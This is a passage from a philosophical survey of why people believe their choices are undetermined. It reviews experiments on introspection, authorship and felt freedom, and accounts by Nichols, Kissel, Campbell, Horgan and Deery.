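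Ninety-nine students tended to agree that, if they pay attention, they can usually see what leads them to a decision (average rating 5.47). The average for the same statement about urges was lower, at 4.69. Another group read about the pill experiment or the detergent experiment, without learning what the original volunteers had noticed. Those who understood the description tended to think, wrongly, that the volunteers would have been aware of blaming the pill (5.23). They also tended to think, correctly, that the volunteers would have been unaware of the effect of "ocean-moon" in the detergent experiment (3.19).

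Kozuch and Nichols suspected that people expect to notice an influence when it looks like a reason. They told 98 people recruited online about a game in which players could share ten dollars with a stranger. Some read that players gave more when there was a webcam on top of their monitor, with a circle drawn round it, and others read that players gave more when there was a drawing of an eye. A webcam gives a player a reason to be generous, since someone may be watching. On a scale from 1 to 6, participants rated the players' awareness of the influence at 3.91 for the webcam and 2.71 for the drawing.

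In the last experiment, students read that activity in the part of the brain that causes movement begins half a second before a person flexes a wrist at a time of their own choosing, or before the person recoils from a picture of a big hairy spider. The students were asked whether they would have known what they were about to do by the time the activity began. Among those who had not plainly misunderstood, 68% said yes about the wrist and 19% about the spider.

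Kozuch and Nichols acknowledge that Western undergraduates have often heard of Freud, and that other populations might answer differently. These answers also don't establish the premise that Nichols needs. Anna could believe that she usually sees what leads her to a decision without believing that she can tell whether it was enough to settle the decision, and the experiments measured only the first belief. Kozuch and Nichols didn't ask their participants whether choices are undetermined, so it is unknown whether the people who trust introspection most are the surest that their choices are undetermined.

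To explain why people overestimate their insight into their decisions in particular, Kozuch and Nichols draw on the "illusion of explanatory depth", which the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described in 2002. Rozenblit and Keil asked people to rate how well they understood devices such as a zip, a speedometer and a flush toilet. People rated themselves highly, but lowered their ratings after having to write out in detail how the device worked. Ratings did not fall for procedures such as baking cookies or tying a bow tie, did not fall significantly for the plots of films, and fell much less for facts such as state capitals than for devices.

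Rozenblit and Keil thought that people overestimate how well they understand devices because they can see the parts and easily suppose that they understand the whole. Explanations also have no obvious end, so someone explaining how a toilet works may stop too early without knowing it, whereas someone tying a bow tie can see whether it worked.

According to Kozuch and Nichols, decisions share these features. When Anna looks back, she finds distinct items (the insult, the anger, the promise) that plausibly played a part, and putting them in order feels like a successful explanation. Neither she nor anyone else knows what a complete explanation of a decision would look like, so she can't tell that hers is incomplete. Her explanation is also rarely proved wrong. This is a hypothesis, which Kozuch and Nichols's experiments did not test. One could test it with Rozenblit and Keil's method, by having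 people write out exactly how they came to a decision and seeing whether their confidence drops.

### Taking credit for an act

The belief in ultimate control includes the belief that the act came from the person. The American psychologist Daniel Wegner tried to explain why acts feel this way. He thought that the mind works out whether it caused an act much as it works out whether one billiard ball moved another. *The influence of high-level beliefs on self-regulatory engagement* summarises his view that people tend to think themselves responsible for an act if their intention came at a suitable interval before it and was consistent with it, and if there is no other reasonable explanation. Anna felt that her silence came from her because she thought of keeping quiet, then did so, and nobody was stopping her from speaking.

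Wegner and Thalia Wheatley tested this in 1999 with a setup like a Ouija board. Two people rested their fingers on a small board fixed to a computer mouse and together moved a pointer slowly over a screen showing many small objects from the children's picture book *I Spy*. Every so often they had to stop the pointer, and each then rated, from 0 to 100, how far they had personally intended that stop. Both wore headphones, and the participant sometimes heard words, some of which named objects on the screen.

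The participant's partner worked for the experimenters, who on some trials secretly told the partner to steer the pointer to a particular object, such as the swan, and stop it there. The participant heard the word "swan" 30 seconds, five seconds or one second before the stop, or one second after it. Participants gave higher ratings of having meant to stop at the swan when they heard the word five seconds or one second before the stop than at the other two times, although their partner had made the stop.

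That is good evidence that people's sense of whether they caused an action can be wrong. It doesn't show that this sense is usually wrong, since a thought that comes just before a matching action is very often part of its cause. The setup also made it unusually hard to tell who was moving the board.

Wegner's conditions concern how the thought relates to the act, and they can be met wherever the thought came from. Suppose Anna's past made it inevitable that she would remember her promise. The thought would still have come in time and fitted her silence, and she would still have seen no other explanation, so she would still feel like the author of the silence. Wegner's account can therefore explain why Anna credits the silence to herself, but not why she would think that nothing determined her to be silent. To believe that she had ultimate control, she needs a further belief about herself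 as the author.

Still, the feeling of authorship may support the belief in free will more generally. *On the Foundations of Beliefs in Free Will* (Aarts and van den Bos, 2011) reports two experiments that link them. One used intentional binding, an illusion of timing that occurs when people deliberately press a key and a tone follows. They judge the press to have come later than it did and the tone earlier. The other used hidden hints of an outcome, which can make people feel that they produced the outcome when it appears. Both effects were stronger in people who believed more firmly in free will.

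Aarts and van den Bos wrote that such experiences strengthen the belief, but their study could not show this because it compared people who already held strong or weak beliefs. Lynn, Muhle-Karbe and colleagues, including Aarts, acknowledged that the result was a correlation and looked for a causal link in *Priming determinist beliefs diminishes implicit (but not explicit) components of self-agency* (2014). They tested 51 students in Ghent twice. Before one session the students read a passage by Francis Crick that questioned free will, and before the other they read a neutral passage of his about consciousness. In each session they pressed a key, heard a tone a quarter of a second later, and used a clock face to report when either the key press or the tone had happened.

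The perceived times of the press and the tone moved together by about 100 milliseconds after the neutral passage and by about 77 after the sceptical one. The difference was barely significant on a test that looked only for an effect in the predicted direction. In a separate task, the students rated how sure they were that they, and not the computer, had made a coloured square appear. The sceptical passage made no difference to these ratings. It also did not change the students' beliefs much, and 11 of them believed in free will more strongly after reading it.

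Even a solid result here would not support Aarts and van den Bos's explanation, because it would show that a belief about free will alters the feeling of agency, while their explanation needs the feeling to produce the belief. There is also some reason to doubt studies of this kind. *Are post-error adjustments influenced by beliefs in free will?* (Eben, Chen and colleagues, 2020) used the same Crick passage in a larger, preregistered study and failed to reproduce an earlier finding that the passage makes people slow down less after a mistake.

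### Why not the lights?

Suppose someone throws a ball, it lands in a potted plant, and at that moment the lights go out. Onlookers would see nothing that made the lights go out, but none of them would conclude that the event was undetermined.

The example comes from Kissel's 2022 paper. He had already raised the general objection in *Indeterministic intuitions and the Spinozan strategy* (2018), where he argued that both of Nichols's models fail. People often miss the causes of things. If missing the causes of a choice makes them think the choice was undetermined, then missing the causes of a power cut should make them think the power cut was undetermined too.

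When a light goes out, people assume a hidden cause, presumably because they already know that lights don't go out for no reason. Kissel asks why they don't assume the same about their choices. If the reason is that they already think choices are different, then explaining their belief by the causes they fail to notice presupposes that belief.

Kissel thinks that an explanation of this belief should meet three conditions. It should not overgeneralise, so it must account for why people think that choices are not fully caused but don't think the same of lights. Other things being equal, it should not attribute obviously bad reasoning to people, because a belief so widespread and so hard to shift by reflection probably doesn't rest on a blunder. It should also fit the best available science. He thinks even the best versions of the Spinozan strategy fail at least one of these conditions.

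A defender of Nichols can answer the puzzle about the lights without assuming that people already think choices are undetermined. The defender need only assume that people think they can usually see what leads them to a decision. People don't expect to see the wiring when they look around a room, so they conclude little from not seeing a cause there. The comparison with urges supports this answer, since urges are as private as decisions, yet the Arizona students trusted their view of what caused their urges less. The account can be tested, because it predicts that people will be more willing to accept that something determined a sudden craving than that something determined a considered choice.

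Kissel anticipates an answer like this and objects to its appeal to the illusion of explanatory depth. People also overrate their understanding of locks and bicycles, but they don't conclude that these are undetermined. If the illusion is no greater for choices than for locks, it can't explain why people see choices, but not locks, as undetermined, and he finds no good scientific evidence that it is greater. He adds that the illusion arises with things that people take to be deterministic mechanisms. The answer therefore assumes that people treat their choices as determined, though it is meant to explain why they believe the opposite.

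This last charge looks weak. Rozenblit and Keil attributed the illusion to visible parts and the lack of a clear end to an explanation, and something could have both without anyone thinking it deterministic. The comparison with locks can also be answered, because an equal illusion can lead to opposite beliefs when the visible parts are so different. Someone who explains a lock describes parts that push other parts, and as far as that explanation goes, the bolt has no alternative. Someone who explains a decision describes considerations that favoured it. If both wrongly think their explanations are complete, the first will conclude that the bolt had to move and the second that the decision could have gone the other way.

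But with this answer, ignorance of causes no longer explains the belief by itself. The defender also relies on the fact that the causes we do notice seem to favour a choice without forcing it. Kissel bases his own alternative on that fact.

The demand not to overgeneralise may also be too strict. Most of Nahmias's students who thought that choices might vary thought the same of lightning, so they had no special belief about choices that needs explaining. This does not help Nichols's account, because nobody can introspect a thunderstorm, and if people expect variation from anything complicated, introspection may not be needed to explain why they expect it from each other. His account is most useful for explaining people who treat human choice as an exception, such as the children and adults who thought that water had to boil but that a girl did not have to steal.

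A defender of the belief's reasonableness can point out that Anna's three steps form a valid argument. The fault is in the first step, which Nichols thinks was fair to presume before psychologists showed how much introspection misses. People also don't need to believe that introspection never fails. If Anna thinks that she would usually notice a determining cause, then not noticing one is some evidence that there was none, just as a quiet smoke alarm is some evidence that there is no fire. This weaker premise matters because the students in the first experiment readily accepted that someone can decide without knowing why, so they could not consistently have held the absolute one.

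Scientific plausibility is the harder condition to meet. The experiments support the claim that people think they can usually see what leads them to decide. Nichols's argument requires people to think they would also notice if those causes made the decision inevitable. People could easily infer the second belief from the first, and perhaps they do, but no result reported by Kozuch and Nichols shows this.

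Introspection also reveals only one's own decisions, whereas people say that Mary could have ordered something other than French fries. Simkulet stresses in his review of *Bound* that the belief is about agents in general, and the developmental studies that Nichols cites suggest that young children already expect objects to behave deterministically and people not to. A defender of the introspective explanation could say that we extend to others what we conclude about ourselves. Nichols's model of how people acquire the notion of choice explains the belief about others better, because someone who has learned that choosing involves openness will apply this to Mary as readily as to herself. But the model then has to explain how a small child comes to trust introspection so early, and the results from the Arizona students can't show that.

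Kissel also objects that the strategy explains only one of the beliefs involved. A person who finds no determining cause may conclude that her choice was undetermined, but this gives her no sense that she was active in making it, or that it came from her. An account like Wegner's could explain that sense. The defenders would then need a separate explanation for each belief, which Kissel would count against them, while a libertarian can say that people feel free in all these ways because they are. The objection is weaker if the belief in ultimate control is really several claims treated as one, since those claims need not have a single origin.

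## What it feels like to choose

Spinoza and Nichols both explain the belief in undetermined choice by something people fail to notice. Another possibility is that people experience their choices as open and trust that experience. On this view, as Anna counts to ten, she feels, rather than infers, that she could still go either way, much as she feels the heat in her face.

The phenomenology of an experience is what it is like for the person who has it. In *The Phenomenology of Agency*, Bayne (2008) defends the view that acting has its own phenomenology, made up of "agentive experiences". Roughly, he means the kind of experience that makes lifting your arm feel different from having a doctor lift it. But a person could feel that difference without feeling anything about determinism.

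### Two ways of not feeling determined

Not experiencing a choice as determined may be different from experiencing it as *not* determined. If Anna feels nothing forcing her to keep quiet, she does not experience her silence as determined. But to experience it as not determined, she would have to feel, somehow, that nothing has settled what she will do. Similarly, a closed box does not look full, but someone would have to open it to see that it is empty.

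According to Deery and Nahmias (2023), in *The Experience of Free Agency*, the American philosopher Terry Horgan distinguishes between not experiencing our actions as determined by our earlier states and experiencing them as undetermined. He thinks we can tell by looking inward that the first is true of us, but not that the second is. In his view, people who report the second have confused the two or inferred one from the other.

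If Horgan is right, Anna's experience could be accurate in a deterministic world, so her belief that nothing determined her silence needs an extra premise, such as Nichols's premise that she would have noticed if something had. If Horgan is wrong, she needs no extra premise, and determinism would make her experience an illusion. Deery and Nahmias point out that people would be under this illusion at almost every moment of their waking lives.

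### What libertarians find

The Scottish philosopher C. A. Campbell (1957), in *Has the Self “Free Will”?*, described the experience closest to Anna's. He observed that people make allowances for a bad upbringing or an inherited weakness but still hold the person responsible for something, which he thought was moral effort. A heavy drinker needs far more effort than a moderate drinker to refuse the same glass, and if both make an equal effort, they deserve equal credit, even if only one of them refuses. Campbell concluded that free will operates only where duty conflicts with a person's strongest desire, which he thought was rare for most people. Everywhere else, he accepted that character determines conduct.

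At the count of three, Anna still wants above all to answer back, but she thinks she shouldn't. According to Campbell, she is now certain both that she could make the effort to stay quiet and that she could choose not to. If she answered back, she would blame herself afterwards, which she would not do if she thought she had had no alternative.

Anna also regards herself as the "sole author" of her decision. Campbell explains this by arguing that a person's strongest desire expresses their character as formed so far, and since Anna is deciding whether to oppose that desire, her character cannot determine her decision. From the inside, "nothing determines the act save the agent's doing of it". This is the whole belief in ultimate self-control, including independence from one's given character.

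The certainty about alternatives is a report that readers can compare with their own experience, but the claim about character is a doubtful argument. Anna's character includes her loyalty to her friends as well as her temper, so the effort may be what it feels like when one part of her character opposes another. Campbell would reply that her character as a whole inclines her to speak, since speaking is her strongest desire. If "strongest" means the most intense at that moment, a less intense desire could still win. If it means the desire that will win unless something besides her character intervenes, Anna can't tell which desire that is by how it feels.

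Campbell accepted that the conviction might be "mere self-delusion", but he thought determinists could not settle the matter with theoretical arguments alone. If their arguments succeeded and his description was also right, people would have to deny in theory what they cannot help believing whenever they face temptation. So, in his view, determinists need to show that his description is wrong.

Campbell confined the experience to moral struggle, but the American philosopher John Searle found it in every ordinary action. In *The Freedom of the Will*, the last of his six BBC lectures in 1984, he told listeners that if they reflected on what it is like to act, they would sense that they could do something else right then, with "all other conditions remaining the same". He thought that the conviction of free will comes from this experience, but he did not conclude that it is true.

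Timothy O'Connor, an American libertarian, also described how it feels to be the source of a decision. When he decides to go for a walk on a cool autumn evening, he is aware of things that move him to go and others that move him to do something else. His mood and his long-standing plans rule out some options. Among those that remain, it seems up to him which he takes. He seems to bring the decision about himself, "in a way not prefigured by what has gone before", and does not experience it as a "mere vector sum of internal and external forces".

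O'Connor argued that people should trust their experience of choosing unless they have strong reasons not to, because a general distrust of how things seem would also undermine much of what they know about the world. This principle supports libertarianism only if choices seem undetermined. If they merely don't seem determined, a determinist can trust the experience completely.

### Other readings of the same experience

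Compatibilists have long said that libertarians misdescribe what they feel. John Stuart Mill argued in 1865 that when a person who decides against murder feels he could have decided to commit it, he is conscious that he would have done so if his desire to kill had been stronger than his horror of murder. The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum gave the same account in 1952. If they are right, Anna feels that she would have spoken if she had wanted to speak more than she wanted to keep quiet, and that can be true in a deterministic world.

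Mill and Grünbaum both described how people look back on a choice. Their account fits less well at the count of five, when both courses seem available to Anna with the desires she has, without her imagining different ones.

Another compatibilist reading fits that moment better. Anna doesn't yet know what she will do, so as far as she knows, she might speak or stay silent. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart pointed out that people often use "could" in this way. If a plate falls and someone says it could have broken, they mean only that, for all they knew as it fell, it was going to break.

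The experience must involve more than not knowing what will happen, because Anna doesn't know whether her colleague will apologise either, yet she doesn't feel that the apology is up to her. Tomis Kapitan, who developed this reading in 1986, held that people who are deliberating also presume that they will do a thing if and only if they choose to do it. This is true of Anna's silence but not of her colleague's apology, and the presumption too is compatible with determinism. Oisín Deery has added that imagining possible futures makes this openness feel richer than mere ignorance.

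*Do we have (in)compatibilist phenomenology of deliberation?* (Honma, Inarimori and Miyazono 2026), a survey of the debate, also discusses rival accounts of what it is like to be the source of an action. Horgan concedes to O'Connor that when you raise your hand, you experience yourself as moving it, and do not passively experience your mental states as causing the movement. But he denies that determinism would make this experience inaccurate.

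Horgan explains why it seems otherwise by arguing that the standards for calling something free shift with context. By everyday standards, Anna was free to speak, though she would not have been if someone had held a gun to her head. When a philosopher asks whether Anna could have spoken even in a deterministic world, the question raises the standard so high that no determined act counts as free. People who look inward with that question in mind apply the higher standard to their experience without noticing the change.

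The free will sceptic Derk Pereboom thinks a person can experience herself as the cause of a decision and also experience the decision as determined. A mother who sees her child run towards a road grabs him at once. What she sees and the kind of person she is seem to leave her no alternative, yet grabbing him is plainly something she does. O'Connor could accept this example and reply that choosing whether to go for a walk feels different. The mother's experience still shows that a person can feel she is the source of an action without feeling that she has alternatives.

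Bayne suggests that the self may play an even smaller part in the experience. Anna's sense that the silence was hers need not include a sense that something besides her thoughts and desires produced it. The self could be a placeholder for the location of the beliefs and desires that lead to the action. Daniel Dennett went further and denied that people experience themselves as the source of their decisions. He wrote of a decision, "We do not witness it being made; we witness its arrival."

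Some philosophers doubt that any experience could be as specific as Searle's description requires. The dispute resembles one about whether a person sees an apple, or sees only something red and round and judges that it is an apple. Anna may well sense that she could speak, but it is much harder to believe she senses that she could do so with the whole history of the world exactly as it was, including parts she has never heard of. The condition "all other things being the same" looks more like something a philosopher adds when asked to make the feeling precise.

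Deery has also explored what follows if libertarians describe the experience correctly. He borrows an idea from David Chalmers's work on colour. An apple looks as if a simple red quality were spread over its surface, though physicists find no such quality there. People are still right to call the apple red, because it has whatever physical property normally makes things look red. Similarly, Anna's silence might feel free in the libertarian sense, and the feeling would still be accurate in an ordinary sense if she had the capacities people normally have when they feel free. This could mean that people are not under an illusion every time they choose. It would not make the belief in ultimate control true, because that belief is about the stronger, libertarian kind of freedom.

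### Asking people who are not philosophers

Keith Lehrer introspected in 1960, found the experience that libertarians describe, and wrote, "I cannot believe that others do not find the same." In *The Phenomenology of Free Will*, Nahmias, Morris and colleagues (2004) call this the "universality assumption". Because Mill and Grünbaum had introspected and reported a different experience, the researchers decided to ask people who had no theory to defend.

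The survey covered 96 undergraduates in introductory philosophy classes who had not yet studied free will. The students imagined or remembered making a tough decision and then thinking, "I could have chosen otherwise." When asked to pick the statement that best described what they meant, 62% chose the compatibilist answer, that something would have had to be different, and 35% chose the libertarian one.

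The group also tested a claim by the philosopher J. L. Austin that when a golfer misses a short putt and insists he could have holed it, he means he could have done so in exactly the same conditions. Of 33 people asked to imagine missing such a putt, 24% agreed with Austin, while 43% said they could have made it only if something had been different.

Both surveys show what people mean by a sentence about the past, which may differ from what they feel while choosing. Nahmias and colleagues asked 12 people to choose one of three apartments and say aloud what they were thinking. People said that they liked the hardwood floors or that five miles was too far from campus, and nobody mentioned a self that settled an undetermined choice. But this was an easy decision, and people thinking aloud tend to leave out what they take for granted.

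In 1927 the psychologist Honoria Wells published a more thorough study. Six trained observers, including Wells, first learned the tastes of eight liquids with nonsense names. Over hundreds of trials they chose one of two liquids to drink, then immediately described everything they had been aware of. Most of the descriptions sound passive, such as "Ziv seemed to draw me". When two liquids were almost equally attractive or unpleasant, the observers tended to feel uncomfortable, and one reported "a great feeling of impotence". Many libertarians consider choices between such closely matched options the freest.

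Some of Wells's observers felt that their reports were missing something. When she told them to watch for it, they began to report an experience of "Self-activity", a term they knew from the psychological literature. Wells compared them to beginners with a microscope, who miss things that are plainly there until they know what to look for. Nahmias and colleagues suspect that the observers had learned to have the experience, or to describe themselves as having it. The reports fit both explanations equally well.

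### Sleds, charities and buttons

Deery, Bedke and Nichols (2013), in *Phenomenal Abilities*, got the opposite result from the student survey. Shaun Nichols is also the one who traces the belief to overconfident introspection. They objected that the students had been told to think they could have chosen otherwise, whether or not the decision had felt that way. They also thought tough decisions were poor examples. Martin Luther is supposed to have said "I can do no other" after a day of agonising, and he may have been expressing commitment to his cause without doubting that the decision was up to him.

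Their own participants, recruited through Mechanical Turk, first faced a simple choice and rated how strongly they agreed that it felt as if they could take either option. Those who agreed then learned about determinism, which the researchers called "causal completeness". They read, for example, that if the past were replayed up to the moment Barack Obama chose Joe Biden as his running mate, with everything in Obama's mind the same, he would choose Biden again. Two true-or-false questions checked their understanding. Anyone who got one wrong received an explanation and a second chance, and about 6% failed.

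The rest rated how strongly they agreed that causal completeness conflicted with what they had felt or said, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Situation | People | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined steering a sled left or right | 27 | 4.93 |
| Imagined having steered a sled years ago | 45 | 5.24 |
| Imagined giving 50 cents to one of two tree charities | 35 | 5.60 |
| Chose which tree charity would really get 50 cents | 37 | 5.78 |
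| Chose whether a tree charity or a children's cancer charity would really get 50 cents | 40 | 5.85 |
| Pressed one of two buttons, one of which paid five cents | 41 | 5.34 |
| Did not know which button paid | 38 | 2.66 |

People tended to think that determinism would make the freedom they felt an illusion, whether the choice was imagined or real, morally important or not. The people in the last row had agreed that it felt as if they did not know which button paid. They tended to reject the statement that, if causal completeness were true, they had known all along. Deery and colleagues concluded that people can tell the openness they feel when choosing from ignorance, which determinism allows, so this openness is more than ignorance. They did not infer that choices are undetermined.

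In their sled study, people were no less inclined to see a conflict with determinism when they looked back on a choice than when they imagined making it. This is evidence against a natural defence of Mill and Grünbaum, that the conditional reading is right at least about memories. Misunderstandings of causal completeness do not explain the results, because people who had misunderstood it at first saw less of a conflict than everyone else in the two groups where their answers differed.

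The wording of the questions matters more. In the sled study, people judged whether there was "something mistaken" about how the decision felt or about what they had said. In the later studies, people judged whether they "couldn't really have chosen differently". They had just read that in a causally complete world events *had to happen*, so they could agree with the latter as a statement about such a world without consulting their experience. As Deery and colleagues reply, the sled study avoids this problem and points the same way, but it also produced the two lowest of the six averages that concern felt freedom.

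### Reports of experience and their limits

Honma and colleagues raise a broader worry about the order of the questions. Participants learned about determinism before they judged whether their experience conflicted with it, so thinking about determinism may have changed what they recalled. Horgan's theory predicts this, because he thinks the question alone would raise the standard for being free. But if the question always distorts the answer, asking people directly can't reveal whether Horgan is right. He needs other evidence about what the experience was like before anyone asked.

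A true-or-false test is also easy to pass by guessing, especially if people get a second chance. When Nadelhoffer and colleagues later asked harder questions, nearly everyone who had passed a simple check still agreed with at least one statement that confused determinism with fatalism or bypassing.

The researchers in the button study measured the wrong kind of ignorance, because they asked participants about which button paid the bonus. Philosophers who say that our options are open as far as we know mean that we don't know which button we will press. A better test would ask people whether, if determinism were true, they would have known beforehand which button they were going to choose. They would presumably say no, as they did about the bonus, but this would not show whether that ignorance is what people feel as openness.

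None of these studies tested source freedom. Participants in the sled and charity studies said only that they could take either option, and nobody asked whether they felt that they, rather than their desires, brought about the choice. So there is no experimental support for the part of Campbell's and O'Connor's descriptions that matters most to the belief in ultimate control. The reports of the apartment hunters and Wells's observers come closest to testing that part, and they mostly count against it.

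Famous experiments on the timing of decisions don't show whether people feel that their choices are undetermined when they weigh reasons. In the early 1980s, the American neuroscientist Benjamin Libet had six people flex a wrist or fingers whenever they felt like it. He found that brain activity began a third of a second or more before they said they first wanted to move. These people weren't weighing reasons, and Libet didn't ask them whether the movement felt undetermined.

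People may also differ in whether their choices feel open. In each of the studies by Deery and colleagues, a few participants did not feel that they could take either option, and the researchers excluded them before asking about determinism. The same person might also feel open alternatives in one choice and none in the next. If so, there is no single experience of choosing that either side can use to support a theory about everyone.

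Experience is hard to describe in detail. Most people can tell coffee from apple juice, but few could describe the flavour of coffee as a professional taster would. Honma and colleagues think that details such as whether a choice felt undetermined may be similarly hard to describe, and that people may report what they believe about choosing instead of what it felt like. Horgan and Timmons, in *Introspection and the Phenomenology of Free Will* (2011), consider some remedies, including having people think aloud and a method developed by the psychologist Russell Hurlburt, in which a beeper goes off at random moments and people note what they were experiencing just before it sounded. This would catch people making choices before anyone had asked them about freedom, though the beeper might seldom go off during a difficult choice.

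A libertarian philosopher may experience her choices as undetermined because she believes they are, and then she cannot use the experience to support the belief without arguing in a circle. This would explain why philosophers disagree so much about an experience they all claim to share. Campbell is a partial exception. His teacher, Sir Henry Jones, taught that the free will is the will that obeys the moral law, and scorned people who wanted free will in the old sense of being able to choose either way. Campbell wrote that he had "still hankered after" the older kind of freedom. Jones's theory evidently did not determine what Campbell found when he looked inward, although by 1957 Campbell had a theory of his own to defend.

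## Imagined options and reasons that do not compel

Deery (2015), in *Why people believe in indeterminist free will*, argues that the belief that our choices are undetermined comes from experience, because of how the mind represents options while a person is deciding. If people describe their choices as undetermined only because they already believe it, the belief must have another source. Kissel, who criticised Nichols's explanation, also looks for the source in deliberation, but in the reasons a person weighs rather than the futures she imagines. Both think people could come to believe their choices are undetermined even if every choice were determined.

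### Futures that start from the same moment

Prospection is the mental simulation of possible futures to guide action. Martin Seligman, Peter Railton, Roy Baumeister and Chandra Sripada built a theory around it in 2013. They think people constantly form predictions such as "if I do this here, that will probably follow", compare them with what happens, and correct them. Most of this is unconscious, since keeping track of every simulation would be inefficient. A simulation tends to become conscious when a person's values conflict, and feelings then serve as a common measure for options that are otherwise hard to compare.

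The insult puts Anna in this kind of conflict. In the next second or two, she imagines giving the retort, which makes people laugh but which her colleague never forgives. She imagines keeping quiet, which is humiliating now but a relief by the evening. She also imagines calmly asking him which part of her work he means.

All these futures start in the same room, with the same insult and the same hot face. Anna keeps the situation fixed and changes only what she does, because otherwise she couldn't tell what difference her act would make.

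Deery explains this with causal models, which consist of variables and the dependencies between them. One variable influences another if changing the first reliably changes the second. To find out whether a barometer's needle affects the weather, someone could turn the needle by hand and see whether a storm follows. This test works only if the hand, not the air pressure, sets the needle. The experimenter therefore treats the needle as an exogenous variable, one whose value nothing else in the model fixes.

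The philosopher Jenann Ismael proposed in 2013 that people treat their own choices in this way when they deliberate. Anna's model would have a variable for what she does, with the values *retort*, *silence* and *question*. Her colleague's reaction and the mood of the room depend on that variable, which depends on nothing else in the model. The model leaves out her inherited temper, her mother's view of friendship and the teacher who taught her to count, although they will strongly influence what she does. Leaving them out is sensible because she wants to know what would follow from each act, and knowing the causes of the act would not help her work that out.

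According to Deery and Nahmias, this makes Anna's options feel more open than ignorance alone would. While she deliberates, she ignores much of what she knows, including that her choice has causes. So when she simulates her options, she treats as possible some acts that she might rule out if she considered everything she knows about herself. Deery calls this kind of openness "rich" and thinks people can easily mistake it for real openness.

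The feeling of openness may also seem to conflict with determinism. When Anna thinks about determinism, she has to treat her choice as a variable whose value is fixed by earlier events. It is hard to think of a choice as both free to vary and fixed, so the two models seem to contradict each other. Ismael denies that they do, and compares them to views of a building from close up and from far away. Deery suggests that this apparent contradiction could explain why people in the experiments on felt freedom saw a conflict with determinism once they learned what it was.

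Horgan thinks that people misinterpret the experience of choosing, whereas Deery thinks that the process that generates the experience already makes the choice look undetermined. Deery can therefore say that the belief comes from experience and still deny that experience justifies it. The choice looks open because people represent it with a model that leaves out its causes, and people in a deterministic world could use such a model too.

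Deery's account can also answer the doubt about whether anyone could sense that she might speak given exactly the same history of the world. Anna doesn't need to represent that history. She imagines different acts without imagining a different past, so if a philosopher asks whether everything else was the same, she naturally says yes. The account may also explain why she thinks her character leaves her choice open. Her model omits some of the causes of her choice, including her temper. She notices that she is angry, but she treats the anger as part of the situation, like the colleague, and not as something that will determine her choice.

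The weak point is that leaving out a cause is different from denying that there is one. Deery accepts that the experience only suggests undetermined choice, so something else must turn the suggestion into a belief. A cook who compares roasting at 180 degrees with roasting at 200 also leaves out what will cause the dial to be turned, but she doesn't conclude that the oven is undetermined. Deery could reply that the cook knows the dial depends on her decision, while her model leaves out what her decision depends on.

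The account also works better for a person's own future choices than for past choices or other people's. If Anna wonders what her colleague will say next, she may predict it from his moods and habits, and so treat earlier events as influencing his choice. Yet most of the Utah students thought that Mary could have ordered something else. People might understand Mary by imagining themselves in her place. They might also rerun their simulations when they remember their own past choices, which would explain why people in the sled study saw as much conflict with determinism when looking back as when looking ahead.

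### Three wholesome dishes

Kissel objects that Nichols says little about how people do experience their choices. When people deliberate, they experience their thoughts as reasons that favour one option or another, and seldom as causes of what they do. If someone asks why Teresa opened the fridge, a natural answer is that she wanted a beer and believed there was one inside. This answer makes her act look sensible. A hypnotised person's thoughts may cause strange behaviour without making it look sensible.

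Reasons often favour more than one option. Kissel adapts an example from the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a person who has resolved to eat wholesome food must choose between three wholesome dishes. One has plenty of protein, another has unusual vitamins, the third provides quick energy, and none is clearly best. Suppose the diner chooses the protein. Her reasons explain why, but she would have been just as reasonable to take another dish. She also feels this while choosing, because she can consider one dish, pass over it and move on to the next. If her reasons had required a particular dish, her deliberation would have ended when she considered it.

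She may then conclude from "my reasons did not force me to take this dish" that "nothing made it inevitable that I would take it". This is a mistake, because something other than her reasons could have made the choice inevitable. For example, the dish may have stood on the right, like the stockings that shoppers preferred without knowing why. Kissel calls explanations that trace the belief in ultimate self-control to this mistake "reasons-based accounts". Such accounts have difficulty explaining why so many people would make it.

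Kissel first considers the possibility that people put reasons and causes in different categories. On this view, reasons support a choice as premises support a conclusion, and asking what caused the choice would be as odd as asking whether 1 + 1 causes 2. People who think the choice came from reasons alone would therefore conclude that nothing caused it.

This version also applies to beliefs, because people hold beliefs for reasons too. If Anna sees dark clouds and concludes that it will rain, the clouds are her reason, so this version predicts that she will think her belief is uncaused. But people do not generally think their beliefs are undetermined. They tend to think they cannot choose what to believe, which is a common objection to Pascal's argument that believing in God is a good bet. The version also conflicts with research by the psychologist Bertram Malle and others, which suggests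 that people think of reasons as causes, at least sometimes.

Kissel's next version accepts that people think of reasons as causes. The diner would reason like this:

1. I experience my choice as not necessitated by my reasons.
2. Reasons are causes.
3. So I experience my choice as not necessitated by causes.
4. So my choice was not necessitated by causes.

The third line follows only if reasons are the only causes, which is obviously false. Kissel tries to repair the argument by supposing that people who are deliberating, or thinking about someone who is, consider no causes except reasons. In that setting, the second line might seem true. But the argument still fails because "necessitated" changes meaning, from reasons leaving no other sensible option in the first line to causes leaving no other possible outcome in the third.

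Kissel adds a "symmetry problem". If people treated reasons and causes as the same thing, they should also make the opposite inference, that whatever is causally inevitable is rationally required. But nobody thinks hiccuping is the only reasonable thing to do.

The change of meaning matters because Kissel wants an explanation that does not attribute obviously bad reasoning to people. The change may be harder to notice in ordinary speech than in a numbered argument. "I had to tell her" can mean that telling her was the only honest option, or that the speaker couldn't stop the words from coming out. Some surveys also describe determinism by saying that events "had to happen". People could therefore confuse the two meanings without going through the four steps.

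Kissel ends with a weaker version and leaves it for later work. People feel the pressure of reasons but know that it often fails to produce the act. They eat cake after concluding that they shouldn't, or reject good advice out of stubbornness. So they might take the feeling that reasons did not compel them as evidence that causes did not compel them either, without treating reasons and causes as identical or confusing two kinds of necessity.

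This version avoids the main faults of the others. It doesn't commit anyone to reasonable hiccups, because what else people know about hiccups easily outweighs such evidence. It can also explain why beliefs seem different, since evidence often feels as if it leaves only one conclusion. When Anna stands in a downpour, she doesn't feel that she could just as well believe it is dry. But this version depends on people using the felt pressure of reasons to judge what causes can do, and Kissel offers no evidence that they do.

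He also acknowledges that none of his versions explains why people feel that a choice is up to them. The diner can think that nothing made her take the protein without concluding that she herself determined the choice.

### An act or a twitch

Suppose a heavy door swings shut and knocks Anna's arm forward. She feels her arm move, but she does not feel that she could have refrained from moving it. Horgan, in *Causal Compatibilism about Agentive Phenomenology*, thinks the same is true when the cause is in her own mind. If she winces at a sudden pain, or her eye twitches with irritation, she may feel that a mental state produced the movement, but she does not experience the movement as her act.

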